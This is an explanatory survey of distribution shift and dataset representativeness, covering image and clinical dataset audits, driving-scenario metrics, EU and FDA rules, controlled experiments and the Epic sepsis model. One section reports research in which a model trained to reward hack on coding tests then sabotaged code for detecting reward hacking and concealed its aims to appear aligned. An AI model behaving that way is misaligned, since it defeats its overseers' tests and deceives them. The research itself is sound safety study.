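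World population is a sensible reference for an app that anyone may use, but not for one that reads American road signs. Missing data also limits the audit. Shankar and colleagues could determine the location of only about 2 million of the 9 million photographs in Open Images. If none of the other 7 million came from the United States, the country's share of the dataset would be 7%, and if all of them did, it would be 85%. Even 7% is above the American share of world population, so the United States is overrepresented relative to its population wherever the other photographs came from.

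The researchers also tested whether the imbalance affected classifiers. People in Hyderabad, India, searched the web for pictures that matched given labels and came from communities they identified with. For several labels, classifiers were much less likely to recognise these pictures than standard test images, and the one trained on ImageNet tended to mistake Indian bridegrooms for chain mail. For some other labels, predictions were similar across countries. Web search relies partly on image classifiers, so it may have left out the pictures that are hardest to classify, and the true gap could be larger.

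ImageNet's bird categories also overrepresent species found in the United States. *Bugs in the Data* (2022) examined the 25 categories that each cover a single bird species. Fifteen of these species (60%) occur in the United States, compared with 8.4% of all bird species.

An audit of 56 studies of clinical deep learning found a similar concentration, with patients from only 16 of the 50 US states. *Validation of a Deep Learning Tool in the Detection of Intracranial Hemorrhage*, which cites that audit, evaluated software that looks for bleeding and blocked arteries in brain scans. Its haemorrhage scans came from 44 states, and the evaluators believed this was the most varied US sample used to study such a tool. But the number of states doesn't show how evenly the scans were spread among them, and it would still be 44 if 90% of the scans came from California.

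A more recent audit, *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models*, covers 171 studies with 209,772 patients. These are the patients researchers studied the systems on, who aren't necessarily the patients in the training data. Of the 164 studies that gave a location, 29% drew their patients from China and 19% from the United States. High-income and upper-middle-income countries supplied 95.1% of the patient groups, and low-income countries supplied none. Within China and the United States, most patients came from affluent regions or cities, which a comparison of countries alone would have missed.

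The same audit shows how pooling datasets can hide imbalances in the individual ones. Of the 83 studies that reported patients' sex, 53 had a moderate or high imbalance, and 26 of those 53 had more men. If most of the other 27 had more women, the pooled patients could be close to balanced even though most of the studies were not. A developer who trains on just one of these datasets gets that dataset's sex ratio, which may be far less balanced than the pooled data.

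### The classifier audit

Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros introduced the classifier audit to computer vision in 2011 as a game called "Name That Dataset". They trained a simple classifier on images from several collections and found that it could often tell which collection a new image came from. As *Assessing Dataset Bias in Computer Vision* (2022) describes, they also looked at the images that the classifier found easiest and hardest to identify. They attributed most of the differences to the collections' goals, but some remained even when they isolated particular kinds of object. A model trained to recognise cars in one collection could also do poorly on cars in another.

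The accuracy of such a classifier has a precise meaning. With equal numbers of records from two datasets, the best strategy is to assign each record to the dataset in which records like it are more common. This gives

best possible accuracy = ½ · (1 + TV)

where TV is the total variation distance between the datasets. In the earlier triage example, easy cases made up 90% of training and 50% of deployment, so TV is 0.4. A classifier that assigns easy cases to training and hard ones to deployment is right 70% of the time. Conversely, an accuracy of 70% on new records shows that TV is at least 0.4, apart from sampling error. An accuracy of 50% doesn't show that TV is zero, because a better classifier or additional features might have revealed a difference.

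Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the game with much larger collections that were meant to be diverse. The main test used YFCC, from the photo site Flickr; CC, a set of captioned images from the internet; and DataComp, from a broad crawl of the web. They trained a neural network on a million images from each to identify which collection an image came from, then tested it on another 10,000 from each. Random guessing would be right 33.3% of the time.

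| Test | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|
| Standard network, 27 million parameters | 84.7% |
| Tiny network, 7,000 parameters | 72.4% |
| Standard network, strongly blurred images | 78.1% |
| Standard network, images reduced to 32 × 32 pixels | 68.4% |
| Twenty machine-learning researchers, 100 images each | 45.4% |
| Network trained on three random samples of YFCC | about 33% |

Blurring and shrinking the images tests whether the network relied on traces of file compression or other fine detail. Accuracy fell but stayed far above chance, so larger features of the images must also differ. The last row is a control in which the network had to tell apart random samples of one collection. A network could memorise which sample each training image belonged to, but this didn't help with new images because the samples had no systematic differences. A classifier audit should include such a control,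 since a score above chance would reveal a mistake in the procedure.

Liu and He also tried all 20 ways of choosing three collections out of six. Accuracy ranged from 62.8% to 92.7% and was above 80% in 16 cases. The other four cases were the combinations that contain both DataComp and LAION, which were drawn from the same web crawl. The audit seems to detect how people gathered the images, which can differ even between very large and varied collections.

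Liu and He also tested whether the differences matter for training. They trained a network on each collection without labels and measured its loss, the quantity that training is meant to reduce, on all six. The loss on each collection was always lowest for the network trained on that collection. On DataComp, the loss was 1.77 for a network trained on DataComp, 1.79 for one trained on LAION and 2.67 for one trained on YFCC. DataComp and LAION, which were hard to tell apart, were thus nearly interchangeable for this purpose. Training on an equal mix of all six, with the same total number of images, gave the lowest average loss. The loss isn't the error rate on a practical task, so these results don't show how much worse a finished product would be.

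Researchers now apply the classifier audit beyond ordinary photographs. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) lists uses on driving images, language data and 15 public collections of brain scans. High accuracy on brain scans is hard to interpret because it may reflect differences in the patients' ages, their diseases or the scanners. An auditor can separate these explanations by repeating the test on patients of the same age, or on scans from the same type of machine.

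### The Warwick method for driving scenarios

A classifier audit gives a single score for a pair of datasets. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2025) proposes an attribute audit for self-driving vehicles that also shows which situations are too common or too rare. It compares the driving situations that developers use for training or testing (the scenario suite) with the real conditions that the vehicle may meet (the target operational domain). The audit excludes conditions outside the vehicle's design limits, so a good result doesn't show what happens if the vehicle meets them anyway.

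Their example describes each situation by five attributes with two values each: clear or adverse weather, highway or urban road, day or night, light or heavy traffic, and speed up to or above 50 km/h. This makes 32 categories. The share of each category in the suite is known exactly, but its share on real roads has to be estimated from limited observations and prior knowledge, such as traffic surveys or weather records. The estimate for a category is

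(n₀ · y + c) / (n₀ + n)

where y is the share expected beforehand, c is the number of road observations in that category and n is the total number of road observations. The prior strength n₀ is the number of observations that the prior knowledge is worth. Laplace's rule of succession is the special case with y = ½ and n₀ = 2. The final step calculates the total variation distance between the suite and the estimated road conditions, which is half the sum of the absolute differences over all categories.

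The method returns an interval because nobody knows how much weight the prior should get. Suppose 40% of the scenarios in a suite are set at night, an engineer expects 35% of real driving to be at night, and 12 of 40 observed trips (30%) were. If the engineer's expectation counts as much as 5 observations, the estimated share of real driving at night is 30.6%, which is 9.4 percentage points below the suite's share. If it counts as much as 20, the estimate is 31.7% and the gap is 8.3 points. The interval is therefore 8.3 to 9.4 points.

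This interval covers only uncertainty about the prior strength. The share of night trips in a random sample of 40 has a standard error of about 7 points, much larger than the width of the interval, so anyone who treated the interval as the full uncertainty would be badly overconfident. A fuller calculation would use the whole range of road conditions that fit the data, not only the average. The Bayesian model can supply that range.

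In the published example, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues generate 1,600 scenarios and deliberately make difficult conditions more common than the prior implies. With prior strengths from 5 to 20, the distance ranges from 0.00114 to 0.00452, or less than half a percentage point. They conclude that the suite is highly representative.

That conclusion appears to follow from the way they set up the example. They describe no separate road observations, and the results match what the formula gives if the suite's own counts take their place. In that case, the distance becomes

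n₀ / (n₀ + n) · D

where D is the distance between the suite and the prior. With n = 1,600 and D = 0.366, this reproduces the published distances for prior strengths of 5, 10 and 20. The method would then be comparing the suite with a mixture that consists almost entirely of the suite, so the distance has to be small. The gap between the suite and the prior is 37 percentage points by this calculation, or about 11 if one works it out from the probabilities listed in the example. Either figure is more than 20 times the largest distance reported.

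The fault is in the example. The general method would work with independent road observations. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues acknowledge that a suite and an estimate of road conditions often come from the same limited data, and that treating them as independent can hide shared biases. They leave tests on realistic data to future work.

Even a correctly measured total variation distance of half a percentage point between the test suite and the road could be too large for testing a vehicle. If each category's failure rate is the same in the suite as on the road, the overall failure rates can still differ by as much as that distance. Half a point is 1 scenario in 200, while developers may need to show that failures occur in fewer than 1 in 100,000. They can avoid much of this problem by measuring the failure rate in each category and weighting it by how often that category occurs on the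 road. This also lets them keep a higher share of difficult scenarios in the suite than occurs on the road.

### Legal and regulatory requirements

Article 10 of the EU AI Act sets requirements for the training, validation and test data of high-risk AI systems, which include systems for hiring, credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's intended purpose. They must have appropriate statistical properties for the people on whom the system is meant to be used and, as far as that purpose requires, take account of the specific geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting of use. Developers must also look for likely biases and identify gaps in the data.

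The Article sets no distance measure or threshold for "sufficiently representative". A developer could satisfy it with an attribute audit, but would have to justify its choice of attributes, reference population and tolerance. The triage developers would find it hard to argue that records from one hospital are suitable for nine others without evidence that the hospitals are alike.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. Cobalt, a law firm, identifies this law as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include the three examples above. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that the delay covers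 sections 1 to 3 of the chapter on high-risk systems, and Article 10 is in section 2. For high-risk AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws, the duties will apply from 2 August 2028.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices before manufacturers can sell them. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices is more specific than Article 10. It recommends that manufacturers explain how their training and test data represent the intended patients, including their diseases, demographics, hospitals and scanning equipment. Manufacturers should also show how the data are distributed on important attributes and report results for subgroups. If an attribute is unavailable, they should explain why and justify using the data without it. If they use data from other countries, they should compare them with American patients and medical practice.

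The draft also recommends that test data generally come from different sites than the training data. Otherwise, both sets could share an artefact, such as the rulers in some melanoma photographs. The FDA considers a single site generally inadequate and suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate for clinical validation.

Three sites are much better than one but still a small sample of hospitals. If a device works well at three randomly chosen sites, it could still have problems at up to 63% of sites, according to the exact version of the rule of three. Choosing varied sites probably improves on this, but calculating by how much requires knowing which differences between hospitals affect the device.

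The guidance was still a draft in October 2026. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that finalising it is among the agency's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. MedTech Dive quotes the director of the FDA's device centre as saying that training data must reflect the intended patients. The draft itself contains only non-binding recommendations, although FDA reviewers can ask a manufacturer for more information about a particular device.

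In August 2025, the FDA issued final guidance that lets manufacturers obtain advance authorisation for specified updates to AI software, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025). In the December 2024 version, quoted by King & Spalding, the FDA states that test data should typically represent the proposed patients. For devices built on generative AI, the agency has so far published only a discussion paper, which sets no requirements (National Law Review, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026).

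### Differences that audits miss

Auditors can compare a dataset with its population only on attributes that someone recorded. *Gender and racial bias unveiled* reviewed 390 studies of clinical AI and found that 84% gave no information on patients' ethnicity and 31% gave none on their gender. Among the American studies, the figures were 44% and 23%. Some hospitals may have held this information, but outside auditors can't use it if the researchers didn't publish it. Privacy law can also make such attributes hard to collect. Orrick reports that the Digital Omnibus extends the legal basis for processing personal data to detect certain biases, which should make some of these audits easier in Europe.

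Other relevant attributes go unrecorded because nobody has thought of them. The triage developers would not compare hospitals on their chemotherapy guidelines unless they already knew that guidelines differed. A classifier audit partly avoids this problem because it can detect differences that nobody specified in advance, but only if they leave traces in the records.

Concept shift may leave no such traces. In the earlier example of two hospitals whose guidelines conflict for 3% of arrival records, both kinds of audit would find a perfect match in the inputs. If the auditor adds the correct labels to the classifier's features, TV rises to 0.03, but the best possible accuracy is 51.5%. The auditor would then need about 4,400 labelled test records for the excess over guessing to reach two standard errors. Anyone who has labels from the new hospital can learn more by measuring the triage classifier's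 error rate there.

Rare situations are also easy to miss. If infants make up 1% of deployment and never appear in training, and the datasets otherwise match, a classifier can tell the two datasets apart with at most 50.5% accuracy. Detecting that difference from chance at two standard errors would take about 40,000 test records. An auditor who looked at 1,000 records would probably report that the datasets were indistinguishable. An attribute audit by age would reveal the gap.

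Audits can also flag harmless differences. If one hospital's computers store temperatures in Fahrenheit and another's in Celsius, a classifier can tell the raw records apart perfectly. The difference has no effect on triage if the software converts the units first. Auditors should therefore run the test on the inputs the system receives after any such conversion.

To judge how much a difference between training and deployment matters, developers need the error rate in each group. Suppose the share of patients over 75 is 20 percentage points higher in deployment than in training. If the classifier is wrong on 6% of them and 5% of everyone else, the overall error rate rises by only 0.2 points. If infants are 1% of deployment and absent from training, and the classifier is wrong on 60% of them, the overall rate rises by 0.55 points. The smaller difference in the data raises the error rate more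 than twice as much, but developers can find this out only by testing the classifier on infants.

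## Experiments that change the setting on purpose

An audit can reveal a difference between training and deployment, but not how it affects a system. Researchers can measure this effect by creating the difference themselves. They can test one trained system in several settings, or train copies of a system in different settings and give them all the same test. If nothing else changes, any gap in the results too large to be chance must come from the change in setting.

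### A second test set for ImageNet

One of the best-known experiments of this kind tried to keep the setting the same. By 2019, developers had compared image classifiers on the same ImageNet test pictures for almost ten years, and they might have tuned the classifiers to those pictures. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) therefore collected 10,000 new pictures by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They searched Flickr for pictures from a similar period. At least ten paid online workers saw each picture in a grid of 48 and selected those that showed a given object. For each category, the researchers then drew ten pictures whose selection frequencies (the share of workers who selected each picture) matched those in the original test set.

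Every classifier did worse on the new pictures, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best one fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. But the ranking of the classifiers barely changed, and a straight line predicts the new accuracy well:

new accuracy ≈ 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

Recht and colleagues split the loss into three parts. Write E_old and E_new for a classifier's error rates on unlimited pictures gathered by the old and new procedures. Then

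new test error − old test error = (new test error − E_new) + (E_new − E_old) + (E_old − old test error)

The first bracket is luck in drawing the new pictures, and with 10,000 of them it is unlikely to exceed one point. The second is distribution shift, and the third is overfitting to the old test set. Later classifiers lost slightly less than earlier ones, which is why the slope of the line is above 1. If overfitting explained the loss, they should have lost more, because their developers had more chances to tune them to the old test set. Overfitting could still have lowered every classifier's score by about the same amount, but shift is the more likely cause.

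A simple model shows how a shift can lower every score and preserve the ranking. Suppose each classifier has a skill s, and the difficulty of the pictures follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Under the model that Recht and colleagues propose, accuracy is

Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the new pictures are harder on average but equally varied, every classifier loses the same amount on the scale of Φ⁻¹(accuracy). The best classifier lost 0.36 on that scale. Subtracting 0.36 from the score of AlexNet, a much older network that got 56.5% of the old pictures right, predicts 42% on the new ones. It got 44%.

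The accuracy loss also depended on which pictures the researchers chose from the same correctly labelled pool. Compared with the original test set, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher on the pictures that workers selected most often, 3.2 points lower on pictures that at least 70% of workers had selected, and 11.8 points lower on pictures chosen to match the original set's selection frequencies.

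In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues traced most of the loss to the matching step. Ten workers' selections measure only roughly how recognisable a picture is, so the picture's source also affects how likely it is to be clear. Suppose workers select clear pictures 90% of the time and unclear ones 60% of the time, and that 80% of ImageNet's pictures are clear but only 30% of the Flickr candidates are. If eight of ten workers select a picture, it has an 86% chance of being clear if it came from ImageNet and a 41% chance if it came from Flickr. Matching pictures by how often workers selected them therefore makes the new test set harder than the original.

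To test this, Engstrom and colleagues had 40 workers judge each picture. The new pictures' average selection frequency had been slightly higher than that of the original ones in the first readings, at 73% against 71%, but it was lower in the new readings, at 80.7% against 85.2%. Correcting for the difference explained about 8.1 of the 11.7 points of lost accuracy and left 3.6, give or take 1.5. The remainder depends on the method of correction, since reweighting the pictures by their new readings alone leaves 5.7 points. Either way, the result supports the view that the new pictures were harder and identifies an accident that made them harder.

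Others have blamed the scoring, because many ImageNet pictures show several objects but the usual test accepts only one label per picture. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) attributes a substantial part of the loss to a higher share of such pictures in the new set. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (Anzaku and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier study that put the shares at 30.0% in the old set and 34.4% in the new one. On those figures, the extra pictures could account for at most 4.4 points, even if classifiers got every one wrong. The explanation works only if the difference in shares is larger, or if pictures with several labels are themselves harder in the new set.

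The ranking is less stable when the pictures change more. *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet* (2025) compares classifiers' accuracy on the original test set with their accuracy on several variants. The correlation is 0.99 for the repeated collection but about 0.6 for artistic renditions, sketches and adversarial pictures. The best classifier on ImageNet is therefore probably also the best for more photographs of the same kind, but it may not be the best for sketches.

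### How many levels an agent needs

Video games with computer-generated levels let researchers control how many settings an agent meets in training. In 2019, Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI introduced 16 such games, called Procgen, in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. They used reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a reward for success, to train agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels of each game. They then tested the agents on levels drawn from everything the game's generator could produce. Every agent got the same total amount of practice, so an agent with fewer levels repeated each one more often.

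Agents trained on few levels did much better on those levels than on new ones. In some games, this gap closed only when the agents had about 10,000 training levels. In many games, once there were enough levels, adding more also raised the agents' scores on the training levels.

This result supports counting settings rather than episodes. But the same generator produced the training and test levels of each game, so the test levels were new draws from the same population. In the triage example, this would be like training on many randomly chosen hospitals and testing on others from the same list. The number 10,000 is specific to these games and agents, and there is no reason to expect a triage system to need the same number of hospitals.

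### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun, one of the Procgen games, also shows how an agent can learn the wrong goal from training that looks successful. The agent earns a reward by running and jumping past obstacles to reach a coin. In the standard game, the coin is always at the far end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go to the end" earn the same reward in every training level, however many there are.

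Lauro Langosco and colleagues separated failures of ability from pursuit of the wrong goal in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained agents on levels with the coin at the end, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still avoided obstacles skilfully, but they often ran past the coin to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralization: in a new setting, a system keeps its learned abilities but uses them to pursue a goal that matched the intended one only in training. An agent that fell into a pit on the way to the coin would instead show a failure of ability.

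The researchers then placed the coin at random in some of the training levels, and doing so in about 2% of them was enough to make the agents miss the coin much less often. An agent that always ignored the coin would still earn the full reward in the other 98%, so its average score would be at most 2% below the maximum. But only the varied levels could teach the agent to prefer the coin, because pursuing either goal earned the same reward in all the others.

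Procgen's usual test on new levels would have missed the problem, because those levels also have the coin at the end. The theorems of Bellot and colleagues imply the same limit for an observer who watches an agent only in its training environment. The remedy was simple here because the researchers knew to separate the coin from the end of the level. In a hospital or an office, developers may not know which features of the training data always occur together.

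### Safety training on chat prompts

Language models can also behave differently in settings that their safety training did not cover. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the intended task. The researchers gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as making a test program exit early so that it reports success. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, chosen because such cheats worked on them.

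The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways the training had not rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts. In about half of its answers to simple questions about its goals, its reasoning included plans to appear aligned while concealing other aims.

The researchers next applied standard safety training, using human preferences and prompts that resembled ordinary chat. The model then behaved well on chat-like tests but remained misaligned on agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools and acts over many steps. A developer who evaluated it only with chat prompts would have concluded that the safety training had worked. Those prompts were representative of the safety training but not of all the ways people would use such a model.

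More varied safety training was an effective remedy, which suggests that the narrow range of prompts was at least part of the problem. In another experiment, the researchers told the model during the coding tasks that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its misaligned behaviour elsewhere fell by 75% to 90%. The same cheating can therefore lead to quite different behaviour in other settings, depending on how the training presents it.

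The experiment shows that chat-based safety training can leave agentic misbehaviour in place. These rates don't indicate how often that happens in released models, because MacDiarmid and colleagues made the effect easier to study by supplying knowledge of the cheats and selecting tasks on which the cheats worked.

### Firefighting coordinators trained on one scenario or two

Simulators let researchers compare training settings while keeping the amount of training fixed. Çetinkaya, Khodadadian and Topcu (2026), in *Brittle by Design?*, trained coordinators for a simulated fleet of ten firefighting aircraft. Every ten minutes, a coordinator assigns each aircraft a tactic, such as protecting urban areas or water sources. One scenario reproduces the January 2025 fire in Palisades, California, and the other is an invented fire near a town in the Pyrenees. One coordinator trained on Palisades,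 one on the Pyrenees and one on both. Each coordinator trained on 150,000 simulated fires.

The score for a fire is 1 minus the average of four kinds of damage (burnt area, cost, emissions and casualties), each as a share of the worst possible, with another 1 subtracted if the fire escapes the region. Every coordinator faced the same 1,000 new fires in each scenario. The researchers also tested them on Salamis, a Greek island that none had trained on, and compared them with a fixed rule and with random tactics:

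| Coordinator | Palisades | Pyrenees | Salamis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on Palisades | 0.972 | −0.113 | 0.381 |
| Trained on the Pyrenees | 0.943 | 0.017 | 0.785 |
| Trained on both | 0.973 | 0.018 | 0.824 |
| Fixed rule | 0.853 | −0.088 | 0.588 |
| Random tactics | 0.860 | −0.122 | 0.420 |

The coordinator trained on Palisades contained 98.1% of the fires there but only 6.2% in the Pyrenees, hardly more than the 5.5% that random tactics contained. The one trained on the Pyrenees contained 15.5% there and 95.5% in Palisades. Çetinkaya and colleagues describe its shortfall in Palisades as not significant in one passage, but in their paired test the gap between the two coordinators was 0.029, with a 95% interval from 0.013 to 0.045, so the shortfall is small but statistically significant.

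They suggest that the coordinators learned little from Palisades because it was too easy. Even random tactics contained 88% of the fires there, so better tactics rarely changed the outcome. This is plausible, but it rests on one easy and one hard training scenario, which also differ in terrain, prevailing wind and the time before anyone detects the fire. The coordinators' inputs also include a code for the scenario. In a new scenario, a coordinator receives a code that never occurred in its training, which might explain part of its failure.

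A second comparison isolates the cause better because the two kinds of training differed only in where the fires started. The researchers trained another coordinator on the Pyrenees but started every fire at the same point, instead of at random within an area of four square kilometres. It scored 0.927 on fires from that point and −0.069 on fires from varied points, where the coordinator with varied training scored 0.017. The coordinator trained on one starting point looked far better during training because it was practising on one fire that the fleet could contain.

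The order of training also mattered, so how often each setting occurs in training doesn't fully determine what a system learns. A coordinator that practised on 75,000 Palisades fires and then 75,000 Pyrenees fires scored an average of 0.467 across the two scenarios, compared with 0.495 for the one that practised on both throughout. Çetinkaya and colleagues suggest that the first coordinator partly forgot the Palisades scenario.

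Small differences between coordinators could be due to chance, because the researchers seem to have trained each one only once. The 1,000 test fires show how much results vary between fires, but not between training runs. The coordinator trained on both scenarios leads the one trained on the Pyrenees by only 0.015 on average across the two, and another training run might reverse that. The Palisades coordinator's failure in the Pyrenees is much larger, and a similar failure on Salamis makes chance a less likely explanation.

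### Driving models in six environments

Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Before Fine-Tuning*, kept the trained systems fixed and changed the test. They ran four publicly available driving models in three simulated towns, in clear weather and in fog. Each model drove five routes three times in each environment. The table gives the average share of the route that it completed, in per cent:

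| Environment | SimLingo | TCP | VAD | UniAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town 3, clear | 84.2 | 57.6 | 66.9 | 33.6 |
| Town 3, fog | 98.0 | 58.4 | 63.0 | 40.9 |
| Town 12, clear | 95.5 | 80.6 | 49.3 | 45.7 |
| Town 12, fog | 88.0 | 80.6 | 40.7 | 54.4 |
| Town 13, clear | 100.0 | 86.7 | 79.7 | 90.6 |
| Town 13, fog | 100.0 | 88.2 | 79.4 | 84.8 |

The order of the four models differs in 13 of the 15 pairs of environments, but SimLingo came first in all six environments, so only the order of the other three changes. Huang and colleagues' conclusion that rankings do not transfer across environments is therefore too strong. A developer who wanted only the model that completes the most of the route would have chosen SimLingo in every environment.

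Many of those changes could also be noise. UniAD beat TCP only in Town 13 in clear weather, by 3.9 points, and UniAD's results there had a standard deviation of 16.2 points across the three repetitions. If a reversal counts only when the lead exceeds two standard errors in both environments, 3 of the 15 pairs have one. The towns still had a large effect on the gaps between models. In clear weather, TCP was 9 points behind VAD in Town 3 and 31 points ahead of it in Town 12.

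In other experiments, Huang and colleagues changed one part of a model's input and repeated the same routes. When they cropped the camera image to 60% of its width and height, TCP collided in 6 of 15 runs, up from 1, though the share of the route it completed hardly changed. Either the lost edges or the lost pixels might have caused this, so the researchers ran the crop again alongside a blurrier image that showed the full view with the same number of pixels. TCP collided in 7 of 15 runs with the crop and 3 with the blurrier image. SimLingo collided in 5 with the crop and none with the blurrier image. Losing the edges of the view seems to have caused most of the extra collisions.

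They separated two effects of delay in a similar way. When SimLingo had to answer within half a second and the car repeated its last command whenever the answer was late, the car collided on 80% of routes in Town 13. When they instead froze the camera image for up to three seconds at a time but let SimLingo keep planning with the car's current speed and position, there were no collisions. In this test, repeating an old command was far more dangerous than planning from an old image. Comparing training images with deployment images would not have revealed this, because the images can be identical even when the model runs on a slower computer.

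### From a chosen shift to deployment

These experiments provide better evidence about cause than comparisons of systems that happen to differ. Huang and colleagues also made a comparison of the weaker kind. They gave the same real images to two public versions of one driving network, one trained in a simulator and the other on real driving data. The simulator-trained version's plans differed from its own previous plans about nine times as much as the other version's did. For a second network, the ratio was only 1.13. Training data may explain both results, but the researchers did not train these models themselves, so other differences in training could have contributed.

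Even a controlled experiment measures only the combined effect of everything it changes. Moving from Palisades to the Pyrenees changes the terrain, wind and vegetation at once, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Changing one thing, such as where the fire starts, gives a result that is easier to interpret. But several things often change at once in deployment, and their combined effect may be larger than the sum of their separate effects.

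Researchers also tend to choose shifts that they can program. Çetinkaya and colleagues made the weather harsher by raising the temperature by 5 °C, lowering humidity by 10 percentage points and increasing the wind by 20%. In Palisades, the trained coordinators' scores fell from 0.94–0.97 to 0.33–0.38. But the simulator always gave the coordinators perfect information, and the aircraft carried out every order. In a real fire, smoke can hide the fire's edge and communication can be delayed, and the experiment doesn't show what effect these would have.

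The size of an effect can also depend on which test examples researchers choose. Recht and colleagues could have reported a gain of 2 points or a loss of 12 from the same pool of pictures. Neither figure predicts how a classifier will do in a particular app, because the pictures didn't come from that app's users.

To turn experimental results into a forecast, developers need to know how often each setting will occur. The coordinator trained on Palisades is 0.029 better than the one trained on the Pyrenees in the Palisades scenario and 0.131 worse in the Pyrenees scenario. If these are the only two kinds of fire, the Palisades coordinator is the better choice when Palisades fires make up more than 0.131 / (0.131 + 0.029) = 82% of the total. Developers have to get the actual share from records of real fires, because the experiment doesn't measure it.

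Some shifts arise only once a system is in control. Huang and colleagues tested a driving model on a full-sized vehicle. The model had completed all five trips along a 143-metre route before they trained it further on 2,667 local examples. The extra training reduced its error on held-out recorded drives, but the model drifted out of its lane on both trips that followed. Two trips are a small sample, but the discrepancy has a plausible explanation. A small steering error on the road changes the next camera image, whereas the next image in a recording comes from a human driver's path, whatever the model plans.

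## Measured performance in hospitals, on roads and in software work

Researchers can also measure a system where people already use it, under whatever mix of shifts occurs there. In hospitals, many of these studies are external validations, which test a finished system on data from a place or time not used to build it. Field results are often worse than the developer claimed. A change in population can explain the gap, but so can differences in which cases the developer and the researchers counted or how they defined success.

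### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe response to infection that damages organs, and early treatment can save lives. More than half of US hospitals use record-keeping software from Epic Systems, which in 2018 released a model that recalculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Epic built the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters from only three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

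Epic claimed an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.76 to 0.83 in its information sheet. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1.

In 2021, Karandeep Singh and colleagues published a test of the model on 38,455 stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, from December 2018 to October 2019. The AUROC was 0.63. With alerts set to a score of 6 or higher, the model flagged 6,971 stays, about seven in eight of which did not involve sepsis, and missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%.

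Part of the gap comes from different definitions of a correct prediction. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when clinicians intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh's team used a definition closer to the one federal agencies use, and excluded scores that came after a clinician had acted. Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was not the one that matters to hospitals or patients.

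In a later Michigan study, the measured accuracy of Epic's sepsis model depended heavily on the timing of its predictions. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* gives the accuracy as 87% when the researchers counted predictions from the whole stay, 62% when they used only data from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% when they used only predictions from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. Such a fall can occur without a change of hospital. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, suspects that some of the model's inputs encode clinicians' suspicion of sepsis. A doctor who orders a blood culture already suspects an infection, so an alert that relies on such clues comes too late to be much help. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) concludes that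 the model cannot separate high-risk from low-risk patients before treatment.

The model's performance also varies with the patient population. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external validations of the same model with results from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, the top of Epic's range. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of several hospitals in which the model did worse where there was more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several conditions. Michigan Medicine's 0.63 was therefore no more reliable than Epic's own figure as an estimate of performance at other hospitals.

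TechTarget's *Data Questions Sepsis Prediction Models, Predictive Analytics* quotes Epic's objections. Epic said that the researchers had chosen a threshold that flags many patients, and had skipped the fine-tuning that hospitals need to do before using the model. It also pointed out that the model had flagged 183 sepsis patients who had not received timely antibiotics.

The objection about the threshold can explain some of the false alarms but not the AUROC, which doesn't depend on any one threshold. The objection about tuning is stronger, because a tuned model might have ranked patients better. The 183 patients are a potential benefit, but staff would have had to respond to about 38 flagged stays for each of them. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the staff would otherwise be doing. Epic (2021) also cites an independent study in which its warning system led to faster antibiotic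 treatment and better outcomes. A model with a mediocre AUROC can still help if its alerts prompt staff to check on patients sooner.

### The second version at four health systems

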